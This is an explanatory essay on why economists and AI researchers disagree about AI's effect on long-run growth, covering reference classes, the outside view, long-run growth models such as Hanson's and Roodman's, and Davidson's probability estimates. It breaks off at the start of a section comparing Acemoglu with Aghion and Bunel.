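# Why experts disagree about long-run economic growth from AI, and how reference classes shape their forecasts

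## The range of forecasts, and what a reference class is

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of everything a country, or the whole world, produces. For a country economists call that value gross domestic product (GDP), for the world gross world product, and they take out inflation so that higher prices do not pass for higher output. Rich countries have grown by roughly 2% a year for a long time, and the world economy has lately grown by about 3%. Since 2023 economists, banks, public institutions and AI researchers have published forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will add to those rates. The lowest comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, the highest to about 30 percentage points. (Percentage points measure the difference between two rates. If growth goes from 2% to 3%, it has risen by one point.)

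Many people on each side find the other side's numbers implausible, partly because the two sides compare AI with different things. Someone who thinks of AI as the next personal computer will expect a modest increase in growth, while someone who thinks of it as a second Industrial Revolution, or as a sudden addition of millions of workers, will expect far more. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the one at hand.

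### What forecasters have published

The economist Tom Cunningham collected the main published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Most of the economists in the collection expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Most AI insiders, meaning people who build AI or work at AI companies and research groups, expect it to add between 3 and 30 percentage points.

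The split between economists and AI researchers has exceptions. In one scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grows by 18% a year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected growth to continue at its usual 2% a year, with AI as part of that trend.

Cunningham's table covers fourteen studies from March 2023 to September 2025. They include studies by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu; by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek; and by the research group Epoch AI. Others come from the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a university group that projects US public finances), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich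 countries. The studies measure different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | Figure in Cunningham's table | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US total factor productivity, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP, to 2035 |
| IMF | 0.2 | Productivity in Europe, over five years |
| ECB | 0.29 | Total factor productivity in the euro area, over ten years |
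| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | US total factor productivity, over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over ten years, by two methods |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labour productivity, in the ten years after wide adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP, if AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | US output, combining a temporary and a lasting gain |
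| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth, if AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Total growth of gross world product, by 2035 |

Labour productivity is output per hour or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It leaves out the extra growth that follows when firms respond to better technology by investing more, so the same forecast is a smaller number in TFP terms. The OECD's economists give their estimate both ways, as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel multiply by about 1.5 to convert TFP to labour productivity. The 18 and the 30 at the top of the table are total growth rates rather than additions to existing growth. Subtracting the 2 or 3 points that the economy would have grown anyway corrects for this. These corrections do little to narrow the range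 of forecasts, in which the highest number is more than 400 times the lowest.

Some entries are also scenarios or model outputs rather than ordinary forecasts. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from one of three scenarios and depends on machines becoming able to do everything that human workers do. Epoch AI's 30% is its model's output at the default settings. Ege Erdil, the lead author, wrote that he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and that he expected such growth to come later.

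Some of the low and middle estimates share sources or methods, so the fourteen studies are not fully independent. The BIS economists took their 1.5 points from earlier literature, including the Goldman Sachs study, and the ECB and IMF papers both apply a framework of Acemoglu's to European data.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* still put the range at roughly 0.1 to 30 points, although every forecast it compares dates from 2025 or earlier.

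### What the numbers mean over time

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *t* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives approximately the same doubling time.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
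| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 16 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 190 times |

Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 extra percentage points of growth a year would leave the US economy about 0.7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year would leave it about 15% larger, a large gain but not one that would transform the economy. At 30% growth a year, world output would roughly quadruple by the time a newborn started school. Economists writing about AI often call growth at this pace, about ten times today's world rate, explosive growth. The East Asian economies peaked at around 12% a year in their fastest decades of the twentieth century, when they could adopt technology from the richer countries they were catching up with.

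A yearly figure also doesn't show how long the extra growth lasts. Suppose a new tool makes every worker 10% more productive. While the tool spreads, the economy grows faster than usual. Once everyone has it, growth falls back to the old rate, and the economy stays 10% richer than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. It compounds, so it eventually becomes larger than any level effect.

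Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek worked through an example of a one-time gain from AI and an example of a lasting rise in growth. They first supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and that cognitive work accounts for about 60% of the economy. Together these give an 18% rise in output, which they spread over ten years. Their baseline was the US Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5% annual productivity growth, which raises productivity by about a third in 20 years. Including the 18% gain brings the rise to just under 60%. They then supposed that AI also speeds up innovation, since scientists and engineers are cognitive workers too, and that this permanently adds one percentage point to the growth rate. Output then nearly doubles in 20 years.

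The 2.8 in Cunningham's table evidently combines the two, with 1.8 points a year from the 18% and 1 point from faster innovation. Only the 1 point from innovation would last beyond the first decade. Penn Wharton forecasts a nearly pure level effect, spread over several decades. In its forecast, AI makes GDP 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise have been. The gain reaches almost 3% twenty years later and 3.7% in 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and is close to zero after 2055.

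This makes a ten-year forecast hard to interpret, and the actual data will be hard to interpret too. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth in the early 2030s would fit either a one-off gain that is still spreading or the first years of a permanent acceleration equally well.

### The outside view and the inside view

The idea of forecasting from a reference class comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman liked to explain it with a failure of his own, which he describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum design, how long similar teams had taken from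 the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been in line with the others, recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and the book was never used.

The two-year guess came from what Kahneman and Tversky later called the inside view. The team looked at its own plan, its progress and the chapters still to write. Fox took the outside view, which means setting aside most of these details and looking at what happened in comparable cases. The base rate is the share of those cases in which something happened, here the 40% that failed. Kahneman called the close match with the actual eight years a fluke, not proof of the method. He claimed only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should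 then adjust for the particulars of the case.

How far to adjust is a question with a partly mathematical answer. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US defence research agency, proposed a correction:

forecast = *m* + *ρ* (*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average outcome in the reference class, *x* is the expert's own estimate for the case, and *ρ* is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. A *ρ* of zero means the expert's estimates are worthless, so the forecast is the class average, and a *ρ* of one means they are perfect, so the forecast is the expert's estimate. In the report's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000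 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

Kahneman and Tversky themselves raised the objection that a forecaster who follows this procedure, always moving towards the average, will almost never predict something exceptional. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch the few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting that many ordinary ones will be exceptional too, and that this is usually not worth the extra errors. A forecast of 30% growth is the kind that this procedure would rarely produce.

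The paper also acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated its proposal systematically. It listed an economist predicting growth among the experts who have a record of similar cases to draw on, but added that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future.

The method was easier to apply to construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large building projects, had found that rail projects cost on average 45% more than planners estimated, and roads 20% more. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, set out three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their outcomes, such as the share that overran by 10%, 30% or 50%, and finally places the new project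 in that distribution.

The earliest practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a tram in Edinburgh for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had put the basic cost at £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, about £320 million in all. Ove Arup used the UK Department for Transport's figures for rail, which were based on 46 comparable projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). A rail project needed 40% on top of its basic cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For the tram line, that meant budgets of £357 million and £400 million, both above the promoters' total.

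Other projects followed, and Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) names London's £16 billion Crossrail line as the most expensive. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* now requires British planners to take an outside view of costs.

### One case, many classes

Edinburgh also shows how much depends on the first of the three steps, choosing the class. In a 2005 business case, the promoters classified the tram project as "standard civil engineering". In the study that supplied their data, that category contained three projects, all of them roads. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, called it unusual to assume that a tram would carry the risks of a road. The promoters claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within their funding, whereas the government's figures for rail implied a 20% chance of exceeding it. The tram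 Edinburgh eventually built cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. It followed a different plan and budget from Line 2, so its overrun can't be used to judge the 2004 forecast. Flyvbjerg and Budzier considered the choice of class a mistake, but they were more troubled by the promoters' faith that good risk management would shrink the overrun.

The choice of reference class affects whether Line 2's budget looks adequate. Based on Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, a project needs an extra 15% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 32% for an 80% chance. On a basic cost of £255 million, that makes £293 million and £337 million. The promoters' £320 million falls between the two and looks fairly prudent. Compared with the rail projects, it looks too low, though both comparisons take an outside view and use real data.

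Most people would choose rail here, since a tram is a kind of railway, but no rule of probability requires that choice. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequencies. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, later named this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where 99% of all spectators got in without paying, but only 10% of the former boy scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred, one of the spectators, is both a Canadian and a former boy scout, so the probability that he did not pay could be 99%, 33% or 10%, depending on which class is used.

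Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the crowd as a whole, but it does not help to choose between Canadians and former boy scouts, because neither group contains the other. The narrower class of Canadian former boy scouts contains only Alfred.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies does not avoid the problem. He goes through the main accounts of what probability is and finds that each either runs into a version of the problem or escapes it by offering no guidance about what to expect. He proposes that an event has no single probability, only a probability given one description or another, and that all of these can be correct together. This removes the contradiction between the three numbers for Alfred, but Hájek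 concedes that it does not tell anyone which of them to act on.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful, but only about forecasts that people make in large numbers. Suppose two statistical models fit a hospital's records but disagree about which patients will return within weeks. If they disagree about many patients, the hospital can check what happened to those patients, and at least one of the models will turn out to be wrong and can be improved. AI's effect on growth over the coming decades is a single case, or close to one, so there is no such group to check.

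The right reference class is also harder to find when a technology is unfamiliar. Flyvbjerg, though enthusiastic about the method, grants this, and he grants that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. He answers that most building projects use well-known technology, even when the projects are new to the people in charge, but that answer doesn't apply to AI.

### The classes that forecasters use for AI

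AI belongs to several reference classes at once. The most cautious comparison is with recent software. US productivity growth fell by about half after the technology boom of the mid-1990s, according to the World Economic Forum's 2018 commentary *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth*. Software kept spreading during that slowdown. If AI follows the same pattern, it could become useful to nearly everyone and still have little effect on measured growth.

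The effect would be larger if AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy ends up using, such as steam power, electricity or computing. Past examples suggest that annual growth would rise by about one percentage point, after a delay that can last decades, and later return to its old rate.

Income per person barely grew for centuries before the Industrial Revolution and has kept growing ever since, which suggests that growth can speed up and stay higher. AI Frontiers, however, groups the Industrial Revolution with electricity and computers, as a one-time jump in living standards after which growth settled down. The arrival of farming, some ten thousand years ago, is the most distant comparison and has the thinnest data. It suggests that growth can rise to many times its earlier rate, although growth in farming societies was still very slow by modern standards.

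The last comparison is with growth in the labour force. An economy produces more when it has more workers, and this comparison treats AI systems as additional workers or researchers whose number depends on chip production rather than birth rates. It suggests that growth will keep accelerating as long as more chips can be made and new ideas do not become too hard to find. AI Frontiers sketches a path on which growth rises from 2% in the first year to 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth.

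## The historical record of growth: 150 steady years or 10,000 accelerating ones

The historical record contains two trends that lead to opposite forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. Economists often use the US to represent the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth of the world economy has accelerated. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades.

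In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson called forecasts of steady growth the "standard story" and forecasts of accelerating growth the "explosive growth story". Both stories take an outside view.

### Projecting from the steady period

Climate economists are among the few people who need a growth forecast for 2300. US regulators have used the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to judge climate rules. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the estimate depends on how many people will be alive over that time and how rich they will be.

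In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) built a statistical model from the incomes per person of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their latent factor model explains many countries' histories through a few shared trends that nobody observes directly. Some countries catch up with the others so slowly that a century of data might not show it, and some move together in "convergence clubs". The model produces a probability distribution over the paths that all these countries could take in the next 100 years. Pooling the countries gives narrower ranges than forecasting each one alone, but Müller and colleagues still describe the uncertainty as very wide. They estimated it from data that include the wars, depressions and catch-up booms of the twentieth century, but not the beginning of farming or the Industrial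 Revolution.

Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, needed projections to 2300. They started from the output of Müller, Stock and Watson's model, censored it (capped or cut off values beyond a limit), and then constrained the projections with a survey of growth experts, whose median showed much lower long-run growth. Their population projections show how uncertain such distant forecasts are. In the median case, the world's population peaks at about 11 billion in the middle of the next century and falls to 7.5 billion by 2300, but the 95% range for 2300 runs from 2.3 to 25.8 billion.

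Davidson used a different survey of growth experts, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2018. On average they forecast that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and every expert was at least 90% sure that the average would stay below 5%. This is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it looks because, as Davidson points out, the survey showed the experts growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. That more or less set the reference class for their forecasts. The survey also didn't mention AI or ask about outcomes that the experts thought less than 10% likely. On average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

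Even the steady period can be extrapolated in more than one way. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, as in standard theory. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a few decades but diverge later. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. On this reading, the record suggests that percentage growth will gradually slow, and they find that professional forecasts already fit the additive pattern better.

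### Hanson's growth modes

Direct estimates of world output cover only the last century or two, so economists have to construct the data for earlier periods. The economic historian Brad DeLong started from population estimates and assumed a simple relation between population growth and income per person, which seems to hold when most people live close to subsistence. The early part of his series therefore consists mostly of population estimates converted into output.

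In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) took DeLong's series, replaced its oldest figures and looked for a simple curve to fit two million years of output. His preferred version, from a 2000 revision, divides history into three modes. Output grows at a constant rate within each mode and doubles more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

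| Mode | Time to double output | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The odd date for industry comes from how Hanson joined the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). With *a* = 1 this is simple addition. A higher *a* makes the change sharper and a lower one makes it more gradual. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for the change to industry. The second transition is so slow that the model places the world of 2000 in the middle of it, with output doubling every 15 years and speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. That hasn't happened so far, and world output took 19 years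 to double after 2000.

Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. If growth sped up by as large a factor as in a past transition, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing was less clear. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the change would already have come, in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the change "within a century or so", with output then doubling every month or faster.

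Hanson also checked what the method would have forecast from data ending in 1900. A simpler version, which adds up four modes, forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry to about 2060. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. Its forecast of a next mode is based on only two earlier changes in human output and a comparison with the growth of animal brains. The method doesn't show that a further mode exists, and Hanson made the forecast conditional on faster modes being possible.

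### Roodman's curve and why it reaches infinity

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single smooth curve to the record. In its simplest form, the speed at which output *Y* grows depends on how large it already is:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing by *Y* gives the growth rate, *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero the growth rate is constant, as in the standard story. If *b* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. To solve the equation, put everything containing *Y* on one side and integrate from the starting level *Y*₀:

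*Y*^(−*b*) = *Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*

*Y* = (*Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*)^(−1/*b*)

The term in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t* = *Y*₀^(−*b*)/(*ab*). Because its exponent is negative, *Y* becomes infinite at that time. If *g* is the initial growth rate, this time equals 1/(*bg*).

Roodman estimates *b* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Starting from 3% growth, successive doublings take about 19, 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 61 years in total.

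Roodman's full model adds random shocks, so actual history is one of many that could have happened, including some in which an epidemic delayed the wheel by a thousand years. The model fits the historical data closely, with most data points falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. In its projections, world output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 10^−69. Growth first reaches 30% in a median year of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

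Nobody, including Roodman, believes that output will become infinite. He reads the result as a sign of direction, and thinks it also fits a collapse, if growth destroys a resource it depends on. He concludes more broadly that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. The tiny probability holds only if the same equation governs the future, which proponents of the standard story deny.

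Curves of this shape have been poor at predicting dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed to about 1% a year long before that date. The best curve of this type that Hanson could fit to his data reached infinity in 2004.

Roodman's date also depends on a jump in growth that has not occurred. The model's median growth rate for 2019 is about 7%, but actual growth was about 3%, a shortfall the model treats as bad luck that will not persist. With *g* at 7%, the formula 1/(*bg*) gives 26 years, or 2045, close to Roodman's 2047. With *g* at 3%, it gives 61 years, or about 2080.

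Davidson made a similar correction in his own model. He divided history into periods in which world output grew by 60%, and recorded how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. He then started from the actual recent growth rate and drew future changes at random from that list, giving more weight to recent ones. This moved the median date for 30% growth to 2093, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. About 40 of the 50 years of delay came from starting at the actual growth rate, and the rest from favouring recent data.

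### How much acceleration the early data show

All these curves rely on estimates of output for times when nobody measured it. Roodman tested how much this matters by pushing every data point to the top or bottom of its range of uncertainty, and the median date for explosive growth moved by less than five years. It moved so little because growth was certainly far slower in ancient times than it is now, and any curve that connects the two will bend upwards.

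The starting date matters more than the precision of the figures. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter periods of history. The model gave a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 when the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not when they began in 1600. Models of this type fitted only to the years since 1950 typically show growth slowing. Someone who thinks medieval agriculture has little bearing on a modern software economy could reasonably choose a later start.

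Poor data weaken the explanation more than they weaken the curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on premodern growth and proposed instead that growth rates rose once, slowly, between about 1500 and 1900. Most academic papers on very long-run growth also describe a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. If this account is right, the acceleration was a single event rather than a trend that forecasters can extend.

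In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested, and rejected, the hypothesis that *b* equals one, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. Any *b* above zero makes growth accelerate without limit, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. His objection answers the statistical point but doesn't show that growth rose smoothly. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1600, since the data are too poor to rule it out.

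The evidence that growth has steadily accelerated is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had lost contact with one another 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in exactly the order of their original populations, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Five regions can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance, although the regions differed in much besides population. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicts, which suggests that a smooth curve leaves out something that happened then. Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, concluded in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data are a reasonable "though ambiguous" fit with steady acceleration.

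Davidson replies to Garfinkel that a single step in the past does not rule out another. Anyone who rules one out has to explain why the first happened and why nothing like it can happen again. This is a fair reply to people who are certain that growth will stay at 2%, but it gives no reason to expect a step this century, whereas a smooth accelerating curve would.

### Why the acceleration stopped

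Growth in frontier economies has not accelerated since 1900. Roodman also fitted his model to French income per person, and every observation after 1870 fell below the model's median. Davidson estimates that frontier economies have grown 10- to 15-fold during about 120 years without acceleration. The long-run curve can be a guide to the future only if something explains why growth stopped accelerating.

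Davidson favours an explanation based on population. In a poor farming society, more output means more food, so more children survive. More people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output again. Ideas matter so much because any number of people can use the same one at once. Doubling the workers and the farms doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes *b* greater than zero.

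Around 1880 the loop broke in the richer countries. As families became wealthier they had fewer children, so that more output led to richer people and no longer to more people. Economists call this change the demographic transition. What happens next depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which treats technology as the product of research but population as given from outside, describes it with an equation such as

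d*A*/d*t* = *δA*^*φ* *L*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ*, *φ* and *λ* are constants, with *φ* below one. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^(1−*φ*). As technology improves, the denominator rises, so growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed. Steady growth requires more and more researchers. If their number grows at a constant rate *n*, the growth rate of technology settles at *λn*/(1−*φ*).

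This accounts for both trends with a single mechanism. Growth accelerated while population rose with output, then levelled off at a rate set by the increase in researchers once population stopped doing so. Davidson had already argued in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that such models predict the steady growth since 1880. The theory also implies that the steady rate should not last, because growth falls when *n* falls, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century. It therefore contradicts both extrapolations, unless something else takes over the role that population once played. AI systems that can replace human workers and researchers might do so, since more output could then buy more of them.

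Roodman raises the difficulty that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Defenders of the theory can answer that the number of researchers is what matters, and that it grew exponentially because rich countries put a rising share of their resources into research. This accounts for past growth, but that share can't rise forever.

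A rival explanation is that research became much harder in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this in several growth models and found that, without the demographic transition, population would have kept rising with output and growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed decline in research productivity. He gives semi-endogenous theory about a 75% chance of being the right account of modern growth, but admits that the evidence for choosing between growth models is poor.

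### The probability Davidson arrived at

Davidson first gave weight to both stories. He trusted the standard story more for the near future, because its data are recent and better. For longer horizons, he shifted weight towards the explosive growth story, which is based on a longer history. On the data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor expect it.

Under this theory, the question becomes one about AI. In an appendix, Davidson gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a top-quality worker could do remotely. If so, he puts the chance of explosive growth at about 60%, based on an 80% chance that such AI tends to cause it and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from other causes brings the total to nearly 30%.

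| World growth over the rest of the century | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | About 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | About 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% on average | About 25% |
| Below 1.5% on average | About 40% |

The report's conclusion gives the much lower figure of "more than 10%", which is the part Davidson considers robust. He wrote that on a different day his estimate might be anywhere from 15% to 60%. The most likely outcome in the table is a slowdown, which neither extrapolation gives. Most of the remaining disagreement is about when AI will reach a certain level and what would then hold it back. Economic history provides little evidence about the timing.

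In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones found 30% growth much less likely than Davidson did, but he had no doubt that growth had accelerated in the past. People need a minimum income to survive, and US income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. If it had grown at a steady 1.8% a year, it would have been at the minimum in about 1760, so growth cannot have been that fast for long before then.

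Jones objected to measuring the acceleration as a ratio. If growth rises from 0.3% to 3%, it has increased tenfold. But if the earlier rate was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. In all three cases, growth rose by about three percentage points. Jones argued that growth has therefore risen by three points before, but never by anything like 30. At 30% a year, he added, people would be roughly 700 to 1,000 times richer after 25 years. They would have to replace most of the world's equipment and infrastructure within a few years, over the resistance of everyone whose business or skills depended on what was being replaced.

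Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to guesses about ancient growth, and said he would rely on it less. But he imagined two economists arguing in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it might rise tenfold again. The other replies that it has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The second economist uses Jones's argument and turns out to be wrong. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude rates close to zero. On practical limits, he pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Raising everyone to that level over 18 years would take 30% annual growth, which he thought would not need much new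 infrastructure.

The imaginary debate shows that Jones's argument could have failed in the past, but not how often it would have failed, because an economist who made the same argument in 1200 or 1400 would have been right for centuries.

### Counting shifts with Laplace's rule

A simple calculation shows how much a forecast depends on the way the forecaster counts. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has occurred in *s* out of *n* periods, the chance of it occurring in the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the forecaster considers every possible frequency equally likely before seeing any data. Here the event is a lasting shift in the growth rate, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the question is whether at least one will begin in the next seven decades, by about 2100.

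Someone who starts the record in 1870 has seen *n* = 15 decades without a shift. If they apply the rule to each decade in turn, the chance of getting through *m* more without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next seven decades, that is 16/23, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of at least one shift.

Someone who counts from the beginning of farming has seen one shift in about 1,000 decades. After one shift in *n* periods, the chance of none in the next *m* periods is *n*(*n* + 1)/((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* + 1)). For the next seven decades, this is (1,000 × 1,001)/(1,007 × 1,008), or 98.6%, which leaves a 1.4% chance of a shift.

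The steady period gives the higher chance of a shift, despite containing none, because its record is much shorter. Fifteen decades are too few to overcome the rule's generous starting assumption about how likely a shift is, while 1,000 decades with a single shift are enough. The record since 1870 also begins just after the Industrial Revolution, so it leaves out the one shift that might have counted.

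Counting in years instead of decades barely changes either answer, but counting in doublings of output does. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, for example, plots doubling times against the size of the world economy rather than the date. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about 17 times during the farming and industrial eras, and at 3% growth it will double three more times in the next seven decades. One shift in 17 doublings gives a 27% chance of another in the next three, almost 20 times the chance from counting in decades. For the period since 1870, I count four past doublings of frontier income per person and two to come.

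| Record begins | Past shifts | Chance by 2100, counting decades | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 0 | 30% | 29% |
| Start of farming | 1 | 1.4% | 27% |
| Two million years ago | 2 | 0.01% | 28% |

The close agreement in the last column is partly luck, and with so few doublings, Laplace's starting assumption has a lot of influence. Hanson's simpler model divides the industrial era into two modes, which makes two shifts in 17 doublings since farming began and raises the chance to 39%. A shift could take growth to 5% or to 30%, or bring it down, so none of these figures is a probability of explosive growth.

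Choosing between decades and doublings requires a view about what causes shifts. If they come from chance events that are equally likely in any century, decades are the right unit. If they come from people trying out new ideas, output is the better measure, because a larger economy makes more attempts each year. Hanson suggested a mechanism of this kind. The choice also affects how unusual the recent steady growth looks. World growth stalled for 1,200 years between 200 BC and AD 1000, but output less than doubled. Since 1970, output has grown more than fivefold without its growth accelerating. This recent pause in acceleration is shorter than the earlier stall in years but longer in doublings, so forecasters have to decide how growth works before they can use the record to judge whether the old trend has ended.

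## Acemoglu and Aghion–Bunel: one formula, a tenfold difference

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 0.68. Acemoglu won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024 and Aghion won it in 2025, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. The gap comes from four of the formula's inputs, most of them taken from published studies.

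### Hulten's theorem

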